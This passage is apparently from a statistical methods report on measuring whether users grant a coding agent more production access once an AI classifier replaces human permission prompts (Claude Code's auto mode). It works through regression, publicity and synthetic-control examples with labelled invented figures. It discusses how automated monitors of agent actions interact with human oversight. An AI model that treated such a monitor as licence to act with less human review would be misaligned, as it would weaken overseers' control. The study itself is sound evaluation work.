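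Many sessions may not have switched on August 14 either. In June, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass permissions mode, where Claude Code runs nearly everything without asking. Users who had pinned that mode and declined the one-time offer to change would have kept it. If none of these sessions switched and another 15% (an invented figure) already ran in auto mode, only 60% of sessions could have switched. A jump of 1.2 points in production access across all sessions would then be a jump of 2 points among those. Bypass users who accept the offer gain a reviewer and had no habit of reading prompts, so their response could be quite different from that of users who did.

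### A step term for each change

The analyst can add a separate term, d M, to the segmented regression for each of the other product changes. M is 0 before that change took effect and 1 afterwards, and d is the size of its step.

This works only if enough weeks lie between the two dates. In the invented series, week 41 starts on August 14. Opus 5 arrived at the start of week 38, so the metric was measured for three weeks with Opus 5 but without the new default. The free classifier tokens arrived at the start of week 40, which leaves only one week with them but without the default. The table gives the 95% intervals, assuming weekly noise of 0.5 points and independent weeks. For models released after August 14, the step begins in their first full week.

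| Quantity | Extra step terms | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Level change of 1.2 points | None | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| | August 7 changes | 0.1 to 2.3 |
| Effect of 1.64 points in week 52 | None | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | −0.7 to 3.9 |

Two AI model releases after the launch are enough to make the week-52 estimate too imprecise to use. Because the safeguard's effect can grow from week to week, the statistical model must separate gradual growth from sudden steps using only the short stretches between releases. Dropping the slope change would give much narrower intervals, but it would mean assuming that users responded fully on the first day.

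Forked subagents are harder to separate from auto mode because they became the default on Thursday, August 13, one day earlier. In weekly data, week 40 contains that one day, and both changes are present in every week from week 41 on. If the analyst codes both as starting in week 41, their columns are identical and the regression can estimate only the sum of their effects. A safeguard effect of 0.8 and a subagent effect of 0.4 would fit the data exactly as well as 1.5 and −0.3. Most software will drop one column or report an error, and an analyst who doesn't notice a dropped column will credit the whole 1.2 to the other one. Daily data would isolate the subagents for only one day, and their effect would be too hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between Thursdays.

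Step terms also assume that the effects of separate changes are additive, which they may not be. Anthropic's case for auto mode is partly that it makes models built for long tasks, such as Opus 5, more practical to leave running for hours. Suppose Opus 5 alone would raise production access by 0.5 points and auto mode alone by 0.7, but the two together raise it by 1.6, which is 0.4 more than the sum. Since Opus 5 came first, the regression attributes 0.5 points to it and 1.1 to auto mode. The 1.1 correctly measures the launch's effect on the product as it stood in August, but it overstates what auto mode would do with an older model.

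### Comparing software versions

Logs that record the Claude Code version used in each session can sometimes separate the effects of changes that share a date. Forked subagents became the default in version 2.1.232. The auto mode default requires 2.1.228 on macOS and Linux, but 2.1.233 when Claude Code runs directly on Windows. After August 14, a Mac user on 2.1.230 had auto mode by default but not forked subagents, while a Windows user on 2.1.232 had forked subagents by default but not auto mode. If production access rose among these Mac users but not these Windows users, forked subagents would be an unlikely cause.

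However, both groups are small and unusual. Version 2.1.233 appeared on August 14, and Windows users who stayed on 2.1.232 after that probably work differently from those who updated. Comparing each person with their own earlier behavior removes fixed differences between people, but not differences in how they respond. Companies whose administrators approve a fixed range of versions are a better source, because individual users did not choose to stay on an older version.

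A version number also says less about what a session did than it seems to:

- Anthropic can turn auto mode off temporarily from its own servers, and sessions that would have used it then start in Manual mode. The analyst should therefore log the mode in which each session started, and any switch during it.
- From 2.1.271 on, some sessions had their actions reviewed on Anthropic's servers, as Anthropic extended this gradually. Two people on the same version could have different reviewers, and a server-side reviewer can change without a new version.
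- Users can turn individual changes off, including forked subagents, with a setting that the version number does not reveal.

The safeguard kept changing after launch. On September 23, for example, server-side review began to cover read-only commands and commands in a sandbox. Such a change belongs in the log even if users don't change their habits, because it may alter the engineering effect.

Companies that use Claude Code can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing their own launch date. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through centrally managed settings. A company planning the same step could keep the approved version and model fixed for two or three months and switch the mode halfway through. Its data would then contain one deliberate change on one day. The estimate would be far easier to interpret than one from a public launch,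 although server-side changes would still occur, the company's programmers would miss security fixes in the meantime, and the result would apply to only one workforce.

### Metrics that only one change can touch

Production access is a good outcome measure for separating the effect of auto mode from that of the other changes in launch week. A forked subagent inherits the conversation and its context but gets no new credentials from the user, and continuing after a usage limit doesn't give the agent access to a new system either. Both features could let an agent make more use of the access it already has, so they are more likely to affect the share of agent-hours with production access than the share of sessions.

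The plan rejection rate has similar advantages because subagents and usage limits do not change the user's decision about a plan. However, auto mode's button on the plan prompt changes what acceptance means.

A new model can change every one of these metrics, since people trust a better model with harder work and find less to reject in its plans. No new Claude model came out between July 24 and September 1, so an analyst can compare production access in the three weeks before August 14 with the two and a half weeks after it. This comparison can detect only a quick response, and users may still have been moving to Opus 5 at the time. Summer holidays also complicate the comparison, but customers who still had to opt in could serve as synthetic control donors to help account for them.

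The analyst can also restrict the data to people whom a rival change could not affect much. For example, automatic continuation is unlikely to have much effect on someone who never reached a usage limit between May and July. The analyst has to define this group using only behavior from before launch. If auto mode makes agents run longer, people will also reach their limits more often, so excluding everyone who reached a limit after launch would remove the people who delegated more.

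### Bounds from assumed signs

When two effects can't be separated, the analyst may still know the direction of one, which puts a bound on the other. Suppose the subagent change and automatic continuation could only raise production access or leave it unchanged. The regression's estimate of 1.2 points then includes any increase they caused, so the safeguard's own effect is at most 1.2 points.

A lower bound on the safeguard's effect requires a limit on how large the other effects could be. If the analyst can argue that the other effects together add between 0 and 0.4 points (an invented range), the safeguard's effect in week 52 is between 1.24 and 1.64 points. Then g is between 9.8% and 13.0%, and the invented classifier loses between 6.6% and 8.7% of its benefit.

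This range covers only the uncertainty about the other product changes. The regression interval, with autocorrelation of 0.6, was already 0.4 to 2.9 points. Subtracting up to 0.4 from its lower end gives about 0 to 2.9, so we can no longer rule out that the safeguard had no effect on behavior.

The limit of 0.4 needs evidence to support it. An analyst might look for a step in the metric when Anthropic made a similar change earlier. Anthropic made subagents run in the background by default in the week of June 29, but Sonnet 5 came out and Fable 5 returned that same week, so a step then could reflect any of the three changes. Fable 5's suspension on June 12 is a more promising guide to the effect of models, because the metric should fall when a stronger model disappears, but people had used Fable 5 for only three days by then.

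Sign assumptions fail when the direction of an effect is in doubt. Without a visible task list, a user might interrupt less often because there is less to react to, or more often to ask what the agent is doing. The September limits might have led people to save their sessions for important work, which would raise the share of sessions with production access even as the total number fell. The analyst should write down the assumed signs before looking at the post-launch data, since almost any direction can seem plausible afterwards.

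### Leaving out the weeks around launch

The analyst can also exclude the weeks around the launch and fit the lines to the rest. This suits disturbances that fade, such as initial curiosity about the new mode or confusion over changed prompts.

In the invented series, dropping weeks 40 to 42 (August 7 to 27) raises the standard error of the estimated effect at week 52 by only 7%. It raises the standard error of the level change by 35%, because the analyst must then extend the second line back to the launch week, which is no longer in the data.

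Excluding a window doesn't remove the effects of permanent changes made during it. Forked subagents were still the default in September, so their effect remains in every later week, and the regression includes it in the safeguard's estimated effect. A wider window can take in more of these changes. If the analyst dropped everything from July 24 to September 3, the gap between the two lines would combine the effects of Opus 5, free classifier tokens, messages between sessions, forked subagents, automatic continuation, auto mode and Fable 5.1. The window should be only as long as the temporary disturbance, and the analyst should report the estimate with and without it. If the two estimates differ, the excluded weeks may reflect a short-lived reaction to the launch, including to the news coverage and notices that came with it.

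## Separating the safeguard from its publicity

Anthropic announced the default change of August 14, 2026 a week ahead, and technology sites repeated the main figures. Hall's *PSA*, on the Apple news site 9to5Mac, reported that auto mode had caught far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test than people had. Such news can change how people use an agent before the safeguard reaches them, so the analyst has to decide how much of that change to include in the estimate.

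### What publicity does to a metric

Coverage changes the mix of users by attracting new ones and bringing back some who had stopped. Even a small influx can hide much of an offset. In an invented example, 100,000 regular users grant production access in 12% of their sessions, and the safeguard raises this to 13.2%. In the same week, the news attracts 10,000 newcomers, who use the product as often but grant production access in only 4% of sessions. The overall share rises to 12.4%, so the analyst sees an increase of about 0.4 points instead of 1.2.

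Regular users may also try the feature out of curiosity. A programmer might connect the agent to a live system one evening to see what auto mode does, then go back to her old habits the next day.

Existing users also learn from the news that they are protected, and risk compensation depends on people believing this. *Risky business* (Hedlund, 2000), a review of research on safety rules and behavior, lists four conditions that affect whether people compensate for a safety measure: whether they notice it, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to behave differently, and how free they are to do so. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* illustrates the first condition with cars. Better brakes encourage people to drive faster, but shatterproof windscreens do not, because drivers can't perceive the extra safety.

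*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) suggests that people may respond to a safeguard without being aware of it. The researchers fitted an eye tracker to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told participants only that they were wearing an eye tracker. Those in helmets took more risks in laboratory tasks, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in those tasks. But this is a single laboratory study, and a classifier running in the background, unlike a helmet, gives users no physical reminder of safety.

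Auto mode would meet Hedlund's conditions fairly well even without news coverage, because users notice that the prompts have gone and the time they save is a reason to delegate more. They can't tell from the missing prompts how good the classifier is, but the announcement gives catch rates of 89% for the classifier and 13.6% for people, which could persuade a careful programmer to hand over her database password. Some of the coverage could have the opposite effect, since Hall also passed on Anthropic's caution that classifiers cannot eliminate risk and its advice that people review production changes.

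An analyst who removed every effect of publicity would therefore remove part of the offset as well.

### Choosing which effect to estimate

An analysis could aim to measure either of two quantities, which statisticians call estimands. The effect of the safeguard as announced is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the company had neither shipped nor publicized it. The effect of the safeguard alone is the difference it would have made if the company had shipped it without telling anyone.

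The effect of an unannounced safeguard matters to a company that plans to strengthen a classifier on its servers without a blog post. This effect is harder to define for auto mode, because no company could remove most of its permission prompts without users noticing. Some would ask why, and the company's answer would publicize the change.

The behavioral offset is usually better measured as the effect of the safeguard as announced, among existing users. That effect includes their response to whatever the news led them to believe, and it leaves out newcomers, whose arrival doesn't mean that anyone has become bolder. But a company that wants to know whether the launch reduced total harm has to count everyone, because an agent can delete a newcomer's database too.

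### Following the same people

To exclude newcomers, the analyst can list every account that used the product in the eight weeks before August 7 and follow only those accounts. The list has to close at the announcement, not when the safeguard is switched on, because someone who signed up on August 10 may have come because of the news. The eight-week rule also leaves out most lapsed users. Calculating the share for each user and then averaging across users keeps someone who opens twenty sessions to test the feature from counting twenty times.

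As a fixed cohort ages, though, its members gain experience and the less committed ones leave, so the share of sessions with production access would probably rise even without a launch. The cohort's own history cannot show how much departures affect that share, because every member was still active just before the announcement.

The analyst can estimate this aging effect with a second cohort, such as the accounts active in the eight weeks before May 8. Suppose the May cohort's share rose by 0.5 points over its first twelve weeks and the August cohort's by 2 points. The 1.5-point difference would combine the effects of the safeguard, its publicity and anything else that differed between the two periods, such as new models or the season.

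### A novelty effect that fades

Following the same people does not remove their curiosity, which fades over time. The analyst can model it by replacing the slope change in the segmented regression with a fading term:

Y(t) = b0 + b1 t + b2 D + f h^(t − T) D + error

Here b2 is the lasting effect, f is the size of the temporary effect in launch week, and h is the fraction of the temporary effect that carries over from each week to the next. If h is 0.5, the temporary effect halves every week.

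In a variant of the invented series, the lasting effect is 0.8 points and the temporary effect starts at 1.2 points. The last column of the table shows the effect that an ordinary segmented regression would estimate from twelve weeks of noise-free data after launch.

| Week | Lasting effect | Temporary effect | True total | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.42 |
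| 42 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| 43 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| 45 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| 52 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The straight line falls by about 0.08 points a week and would reach zero about nineteen weeks after launch. An analyst who extended it would conclude that the whole offset was temporary, although 0.8 points of it are permanent.

The fading term works well only when the temporary effect disappears quickly. With weekly noise of 0.5 points, independent weeks and a known half-life of one week, the 95% interval for the lasting effect is about 0.5 points either way. With a half-life of six weeks, the interval widens to about 0.9 points either way and includes zero, because twelve weeks are too few to distinguish a slow fade from a permanent change. The analyst should choose the half-life, h, from the company's earlier launches and report how the result changes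 with other values.

Curiosity is only one reason a response may fade. Users may also take more risks because of the safeguard for a month, then pull back after the agent breaks something. That extra risk was real while it lasted, so the analyst should report the average effect over a stated period, which includes it, alongside the lasting effect.

### The week between the announcement and the switch

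People can also respond before a safeguard arrives. Some may turn auto mode on as soon as they read about it, which raises production access before the launch and hides part of the jump. Others may put off a risky database migration until they have the protection, which lowers production access before the launch and exaggerates the jump. Some developers heard the message before August 7. At a conference in July, Anthropic staff said that almost everyone at the company used auto mode, and that the risk of attacks such as prompt injection was far lower than with an average human reviewer.

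How much the news biases the estimate depends on the method. Suppose the news raises production access by 0.5 points in week 40 (August 7 to 13) of the original invented series. With ordinary least squares, the estimated level change falls only from 1.20 to 1.15 points. With a correction for an autocorrelation of 0.6, it falls to about 0.9, because the correction gives more weight to the jump between weeks 40 and 41. Leaving out week 40, so that the baseline ends on August 6, avoids this bias with either method.

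That week could also be useful in itself, since users had the news but not the new default. If production access rose above its projected value, the reason might be that people believed the news. But on the same day Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's tokens, and auto mode was already available to anyone who wanted it, so people might instead have tried it because it had become cheaper. Hall describes the charge as a small number of extra tokens per action, so the price effect may be modest, but it matters more to someone who often reaches a usage limit.

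The analyst could follow everyone who had pinned Manual mode before August 7, whatever they did later. Looking only at people who stayed in Manual mode that week would exclude those whom the news persuaded most. People who had pinned Manual mode are probably more cautious than other users, so their response may understate the average.

A single week is also a small sample. With noise of 0.5 points, the projection for week 40 is uncertain by about 1 point either way, almost as much as the entire level change. Enterprise customers provide better evidence because they switched longer after the news and did not get the free tokens, although they too might have changed their habits before switching.

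### The antidepressant warnings of 2003 and 2004

A disputed study of drug warnings shows how hard these choices are with real data. In 2003 and 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents, then required a boxed warning on the label. Newspapers and television covered the warnings heavily. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2014) used an interrupted time series to examine what happened after the warnings.

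The study used records from 11 US health plans covering about 7.5 million people. The baseline ran for 15 quarters, from early 2000 to the third quarter of 2003. The analysis excluded the next five quarters, when the FDA issued its advisories and the boxed warning, to allow for early reactions and give doctors and patients time to adjust. The remaining 24 quarters ran to the end of 2010. The model included a curved trend after the warnings because the response did not follow a straight line.

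The table shows the estimated change in the second year after the warnings, relative to the projected baseline, with 95% intervals.

| Age group | Antidepressant use | Poisonings by psychotropic drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% (−33.0 to −29.0) | +21.7% (4.9 to 38.5) |
| 18–29 | −24.3% (−25.4 to −23.2) | +33.7% (26.9 to 40.4) |
| 30–64 | −14.5% (−16.0 to −12.9) | +5.2% (−6.5 to 16.9) |

Lu and colleagues used the poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts because the plans recorded deliberate self-harm inconsistently. The relative increases correspond to about 77 additional poisonings among 2.5 million young people. The researchers found no change in completed suicides in any age group.

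The study followed a rolling cohort, so each quarter included whoever was enrolled at the time. This was reasonable, since few people choose a health insurer because of a drug warning, but the announcement of a new AI feature can attract customers.

The estimates combine the effects of the warnings and their publicity. In *Authors' reply to Mosholder and colleagues*, Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014) called the "alarming worldwide publicity" that exaggerated the FDA's warnings the most important intervention. When the FDA extended its warnings to young adults in May 2007, the study found no further abrupt change in antidepressant use. This is only weak evidence that a warning without heavy coverage has little effect, because young adults had already cut back by then.

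Subtracting a comparison group would not have isolated the effect of the warnings either. The study included adults over 30 as a control group. The FDA never aimed the warnings at them, but their antidepressant use also fell, by 14.5%. Subtracting that decline from the adolescents' decline would have removed nearly half of the estimated effect, including any response that adults had to the same news.

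Researchers also disagree about whether the effect faded. Lu and colleagues found that use among adolescents recovered somewhat after 2008 but stayed below its 2004 level. They could not tell whether the original effect had worn off or the FDA's 2007 message, which also mentioned the risks of leaving depression untreated, had encouraged prescribing. *Duty to Warn*, a paper defending the warnings, cites research in which use returned to its pre-warning level within five years. That return would not prove the effect had ended, because use had been rising before the warnings and might have been much higher without them.

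### The dispute over the proxy

The study's most contested finding is the rise in suicide attempts. *BMJ* published seven critical letters, according to The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014), and much of the criticism concerned the proxy. Lu and colleagues had cited earlier research by Catherine Barber and two colleagues to validate the proxy, but Barber's group objected. According to Mad in America's *Here's the Real Data* (2014), they wrote that the proxy missed 60% of the hospital cases coded as deliberate self-harm, and that a third of the cases it did capture were not self-harm. They also pointed to five national data sources that showed no increase in attempts.

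Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014), in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum, Nardo, Bartlett, Moore, Case, Gøtzsche*, answered with data from three of their health plans. In those plans, the proxy captured roughly 30% to 60% of suicide attempts, and 62% to 80% of the adolescent poisonings it counted were intentional overdoses. They argued that missing many attempts makes a change harder to detect but does not bias a time series.

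That is correct if the proxy misses the same share of attempts every year and the share of poisonings unrelated to suicide attempts also stays constant. In Psychiatric News' *Are FDA Antidepressant Warnings Linked to Rise in Youth Suicides?* (2014), the psychiatrist Mark Olfson noted that unintentional poisonings from stimulants had risen substantially, which is a reason to doubt the second condition. If a third of the adolescent poisonings were unrelated to suicide attempts, a rise of about two-thirds in those alone would produce the whole 21.7% increase.

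In reply to the general criticism, Lu and colleagues said that their data showed a break at a date they had specified in advance, not a gradual trend. A slow rise in stimulant use would not produce such a break. However, the regression excluded five quarters, so it can only place the break within a fifteen-month window. When they counted poisonings by any drug as a check, they found an increase of 13.9% among adolescents but no change among young adults, the group with the largest increase in the original measure. The larger count could have hidden a small change in psychotropic poisonings, but it does not confirm one.

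The fall in antidepressant use after the FDA's warnings is much better established than the rise in suicide attempts. Later work has not settled the question. *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (Psychiatric News, 2020) reported a study that found more suicide deaths among young people after the warnings. But *Duty to Warn* argues that the warnings made doctors more careful and led more young patients to receive psychotherapy.

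Production access is a proxy too, for the risk that users take. It is reliable across a launch only if sessions with access carry about the same risk before and after. If news of a safeguard leads curious users to connect their agents to demonstration servers that the logs label as production, the metric will rise with almost no increase in danger. Evaluators can detect this by checking what the agent could have damaged in a sample of sessions from both periods.

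## Building a synthetic control from other products and user segments

It is hard to separate a safeguard's effects from those of other changes that arrive within days of it using only the product's own history. Donors, the products and user segments that went through August 2026 without the new default, can help because some of the same changes may have reached them. A synthetic control is a weighted average of these donors, and its performance depends on which donors the analyst includes and how much weight each one gets.

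### Choosing the weights

In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) set out the method in a study of a large tobacco control program that California began in 1988. They compared California with a weighted average of other states and estimated that by 2000 the program had reduced annual cigarette sales in California by about 26 packs per person.

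The table shows the method applied to an invented product and three invented donors. Each figure is the percentage of sessions with production access, and the safeguard ships in week 41.

| Week | Donor A (weight 0.5) | Donor B (weight 0.3) | Donor C (weight 0.2) | Weighted average | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 0 |
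| 30 | 15 | 10 | 14 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| 40 | 18 | 9 | 13 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| 52 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 |

The software tries many combinations of weights and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between the product's value and the weighted average across the pre-launch weeks. Here the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 reproduce the product's values exactly, which almost never happens with real data. In week 52 the same weights give 10 + 3 + 3 = 16 and the product's value is 19, so the estimated effect is 3 points. That makes g 18.8%, and the invented classifier with an engineering effect of 60% would lose 12.5% of its benefit.

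The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so the weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest donor values. Weights that sum to one only make sense for outcomes that don't depend on a product's size, such as a share of sessions. To match a product with ten million sessions a week to donors with one million each, an analyst would first have to convert the counts to rates.

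Most donors usually receive a weight of zero. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates this with the effect of German reunification on West German incomes. Only five of the 16 industrialized countries in the donor pool received any weight: Austria (0.42), the United States (0.22), Japan (0.16), Switzerland (0.11) and the Netherlands (0.09). Their weighted average income per head for 1981–90 was $15,802, against $15,809 in West Germany and $13,669 for a simple average of all 16. Short lists like this let a reader judge whether the comparison makes sense. For example, a reader could reasonably object if a customer-support chatbot had a weight of 0.4 in a coding agent's synthetic control.

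Analysts often match on other characteristics, such as the share of users who program for a living or the typical size of the customer's company. Abadie warns against relying on the metric's past alone, because the match then has to capture these characteristics indirectly. The analyst must decide how closely to match each characteristic. One option is to split the pre-launch period in half, calculate weights from the first half under several settings, and choose a setting whose weights predict the second half well.

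Choosing the donors and weights requires no post-launch data, so the analyst can fix them before anyone knows the result and keep a dated record as proof. If people might respond before the launch, Abadie and colleagues advise dating the launch to the first period in which the outcome could react. For auto mode, that means calculating the weights from data through August 6, the day before the announcement.

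### Why a long match is better evidence

Two series can move together for a while by coincidence. Abadie and colleagues explain when a match is informative with a model of what unit j's metric would be in week t without the safeguard:

Y(j, t) = d(t) + θ(t) Z(j) + λ(t) μ(j) + noise

The term d(t) affects every unit equally. Z(j) represents traits the analyst can observe, such as the share of paying users, and μ(j) represents traits the analyst can't, such as how many users are hobbyists. θ(t) and λ(t) are the effects of those traits on the metric in week t. For example, hobbyists probably lower the share of sessions with production access more at Christmas, when they have time for their own projects.

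If the weighted donors have the same traits as the product on average, they will move with it in later weeks, apart from noise. The analyst cannot check μ directly. But if the weighted average followed the product through a Christmas, two model releases and a change in usage limits, it probably has about the same share of hobbyists. A match over eight quiet weeks is much weaker evidence, because λ hardly changed and noise alone could have produced the match.

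A common alternative, difference-in-differences, subtracts the donors' average change from the product's change. It assumes that users' unobserved traits have a constant effect over time, so its estimate would be biased if the product had more hobbyists than its donors and the evaluation period included Christmas, when hobbyists' usage may change differently from other users'.

Synthetic control still assumes that the relation between the product and its donors stays the same after launch. Bellot and van der Schaar (2021), in *Policy Analysis using Synthetic Controls in Continuous-Time*, consider this implausible for many systems that change over time, and propose a neural network that lets the relation vary. In their tests on a simulated chaotic system, the average error fell only from 0.052 to 0.048. Forty weekly values from one product are unlikely to justify the extra flexibility. Their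 warning about series that are misaligned in time is more useful here. If one company's weeks start on Monday and another's on Friday, the analyst should recalculate both weekly series from daily data.

### Overfitting and poor fit

Overfitting means matching the noise in the pre-launch data. The risk rises with the number of donors and falls with the number of pre-launch weeks. If an analyst splits a company's business customers into 200 segments and has 40 weeks of data, some combination of segments will probably follow the product's random ups and downs closely. That match will not continue after launch.

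A very close fit can be a sign of overfitting. Suppose the invented product and donors each have their own weekly noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Even the correct weights would typically miss the product by 0.5 × √(1 + 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.6 points, so a weighted average that stays within 0.2 points is following the noise. The analyst can confirm this by calculating the weights from weeks 1 to 20 and checking how far the average strays from the product in weeks 21 to 40.

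The best protection against a misleading match is a short list of plausible donors. Abadie advises leaving out any unit the analyst considers unsuitable, because a large pool makes it easier to match the past with donors whose hidden traits are very different from the treated unit's. Even a good match can mislead if the donors differ greatly from one another. For example, the average of a company of beginners and a company of experts may not behave like a company of intermediate users.

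The opposite problem arises when no combination of donors can match a product. If a product's users grant production access in 25% of sessions and no donor exceeds 20%, no weighted average of the donors can reach 25%. Abadie and colleagues recommend against using a synthetic control when the fit is poor. Other researchers have tried to improve the fit instead.

When no weighted average of the donors matches the product's level, one fix is to add a constant, so that the donors have to match only the product's movements. This assumes that the difference in level would have stayed the same without the safeguard. Another fix is to allow negative weights. If the product is at 25% and the donors are at 20% and 10%, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 match it exactly, but they also multiply any random movement in the higher donor by 1.5.

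Augmented synthetic control, which Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein published in 2021, keeps the usual weights and corrects for what they fail to match:

counterfactual = Σ w(j) Y(j) + [m(product) − Σ w(j) m(j)]

Here m is a forecast of a unit's post-launch value from its pre-launch data, based on a regression across the donors. Suppose the weighted average is 0.5 points below the product before launch, and the regression shows that donors one point higher before launch were typically 0.8 points higher afterwards. The correction is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points, so a counterfactual of 16 becomes 16.4 and the estimated effect falls from 3 to 2.6. If the pre-launch match is exact, the bracketed term is zero. The correction depends on the quality of the regression, and three donors are far too few to fit one reliably. It can also amount to giving some donors negative weights, which brings back some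 of the extrapolation that the original method avoids.

### Possible donors for a safeguard launch

A useful donor resembles the product but is not affected by the launch. Few candidates meet both conditions, because the segments most like the product are usually the first the launch reaches. The table lists candidate donors for Claude Code's change of default on August 14, 2026.

| Donor | Main difference from the switched users | Who holds the data | When it stops being untreated |
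|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, API and cloud customers | Company administrators, company budgets, probably more work on live systems | Anthropic; each customer for its own staff | September 25 to 28, or earlier if an administrator switches |
| Team organizations with a managed default | An administrator chose the mode | Anthropic; each organization for its own staff | When the administrator changes the setting |
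| Individuals who pinned Manual mode | Probably more cautious | Anthropic | When they accept an offer to switch |
| Other Claude apps | Different tasks, but some of the same people | Anthropic | Late October, according to Anthropic's plan |
| Rival agents such as Codex | Different model, users and permission rules | The rival company | Before the launch, in Codex's case |
| Public proxies | Mostly open-source and hobby projects | Anyone | No clear date |

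Enterprise, API and cloud customers are the obvious first donors because they use the same software. If forked subagents reached them in the same week as everyone else, their metric also reflects that change, so the comparison removes much of its effect, which step terms in a regression could not do. These customers also received the September 1 model, but the comparison removes the effect of a release only to the extent that donors and the product respond to it alike.

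They provide only six full weeks of comparison, from August 14 to September 24, which may be enough to estimate an immediate jump but is too short to show whether the offset keeps growing. They also had to keep paying for the classifier's tokens, so the estimated effect includes any response to the lower price on the other plans.

Some companies had adopted auto mode well before August. Anthropic names Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health, and reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a classifier denial. The analyst should identify such companies by their settings on August 6 and remove them from the donor pool. Companies that switched after the announcement should stay in, because they are probably the ones most eager to delegate. Without them, the remaining donors would look more cautious than they should, and the offset would look too large.

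Team organizations whose administrators had already set Manual mode as the default are a smaller but useful comparison group. Their settings did not change on August 14, although they were on one of the switched plans and received the free classifier tokens. Individual users in these organizations did not choose the setting, so they should differ less from switched users than people who pinned Manual mode themselves. But their administrators may be stricter in other ways, for instance about who gets production passwords.

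Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default in its other apps only in the last week of October, so those apps would provide a longer comparison. But people use them for different work, and they may have no equivalent of production access. Someone who learns to trust auto mode in Claude Code may also start to supervise the other apps less closely.

Rival agents would help most with changes specific to Anthropic, such as a new Claude model, because their users did not receive them. But Codex is a poor donor because it already had Auto-review. According to Anthropic, OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review in the week before the August 7 announcement. If Codex users responded by taking more risk, the synthetic control would rise and hide part of the offset in Claude Code. Protection also varies within Codex. OpenAI explains that Auto-review handles only requests that would otherwise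 pause for a person, and that businesses can replace part of its policy with their own. The analyst would need to know which users had Auto-review on, and only OpenAI has that information for all of them. A company whose developers use several agents could log them all, but it would be comparing many of the same people with themselves.

Researchers outside these companies must rely on public traces, such as public code changes that carry an agent's signature. They could calculate the share of each agent's public changes that touch deployment files and use other agents as donors. This is a weak substitute for production access, because most public projects have no live system to damage and many programmers remove the signature.

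### Contaminated donors

A donor is contaminated if the launch changes its metric. Let N(j) be donor j's value without the launch and s(j) the amount by which the launch moves it, so the analyst observes N(j) + s(j). Suppose the weights are correct, meaning that Σ w(j) N(j) equals the product's own counterfactual N. If the true effect on the product is τ, the analyst observes N + τ for the product and calculates

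estimate = (N + τ) − Σ w(j) [N(j) + s(j)] = τ − Σ w(j) s(j)

The bias is therefore minus the weighted sum of the changes in the donors.

In the invented example, suppose news about the safeguard raised production access on donor A by 2 points. Without the news, donor A would have stood at 18 in week 52 instead of 20, and the weighted average would have been 15. The true effect is then 19 − 15 = 4 points, and contamination lowers the estimate by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. The relative error in g is larger than the relative error in the effect, because contamination both shrinks the estimated effect and raises the baseline. The true g is 4/15, or 26.7%, against the estimated 18.8%, and the invented classifier loses 17.8% of its benefit instead of 12.5%.

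Removing donor A would not help. The product was at 14.3% in week 40, and donors B and C were at 9% and 13%, so no average of those two could have matched it.

Contamination can also make the estimated offset too high. This happens if the launch draws a rival agent's boldest users to the product, which lowers the rival's metric and makes s(j) negative.

If customers in a donor segment switch early, the analyst can correct for it approximately. Let f(j) be the fraction of donor j's sessions that switched. If the launch affects these sessions as strongly as it affects the product's average session, then s(j) = f(j) τ, and the estimate equals τ [1 − Σ w(j) f(j)]. Suppose an Enterprise segment has a weight of 0.6, a tenth of its sessions switched early, and no other donor changed. The estimate is then 94% of the true effect, so dividing it by 0.94 corrects it. The early switchers may well be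 the most enthusiastic users, in which case the correction is too small.

News is harder to handle because it can reach every donor. If it raised all of them by 1 point, the bias would be −1 point whatever the weights, since the weights sum to one. If it also raised the product by 1 point, the estimate would measure the effect of the safeguard without its publicity. An analyst who wants the effect including publicity would have to add the news effect back, but could not estimate its size from the donors.

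### When contaminated donors are worse than none

The alternative is to forecast the counterfactual from the product's own past, so that contaminated donors cannot bias the estimate. Celli and colleagues work out which effects each approach can recover. If the analyst can identify units the launch did not touch, comparisons with them recover the effect on the treated units. If the analyst cannot identify such units, or if the launch reaches every unit, comparisons between units generally cannot recover the total effect, even with unlimited data. Forecasts still can, provided the old pattern would have continued without the launch.

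One simulation covered 3,109 US counties, of which 200 received a policy whose effects spilled over to every neighboring county. It used a form of difference-in-differences rather than a synthetic control, but contamination biases both methods in the same way. The true average effect on the treated counties was 5.45.

| Method | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with correctly identified clean counties | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
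| Comparison with contaminated counties | −0.41 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Machine learning forecast | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Extended straight-line trend | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

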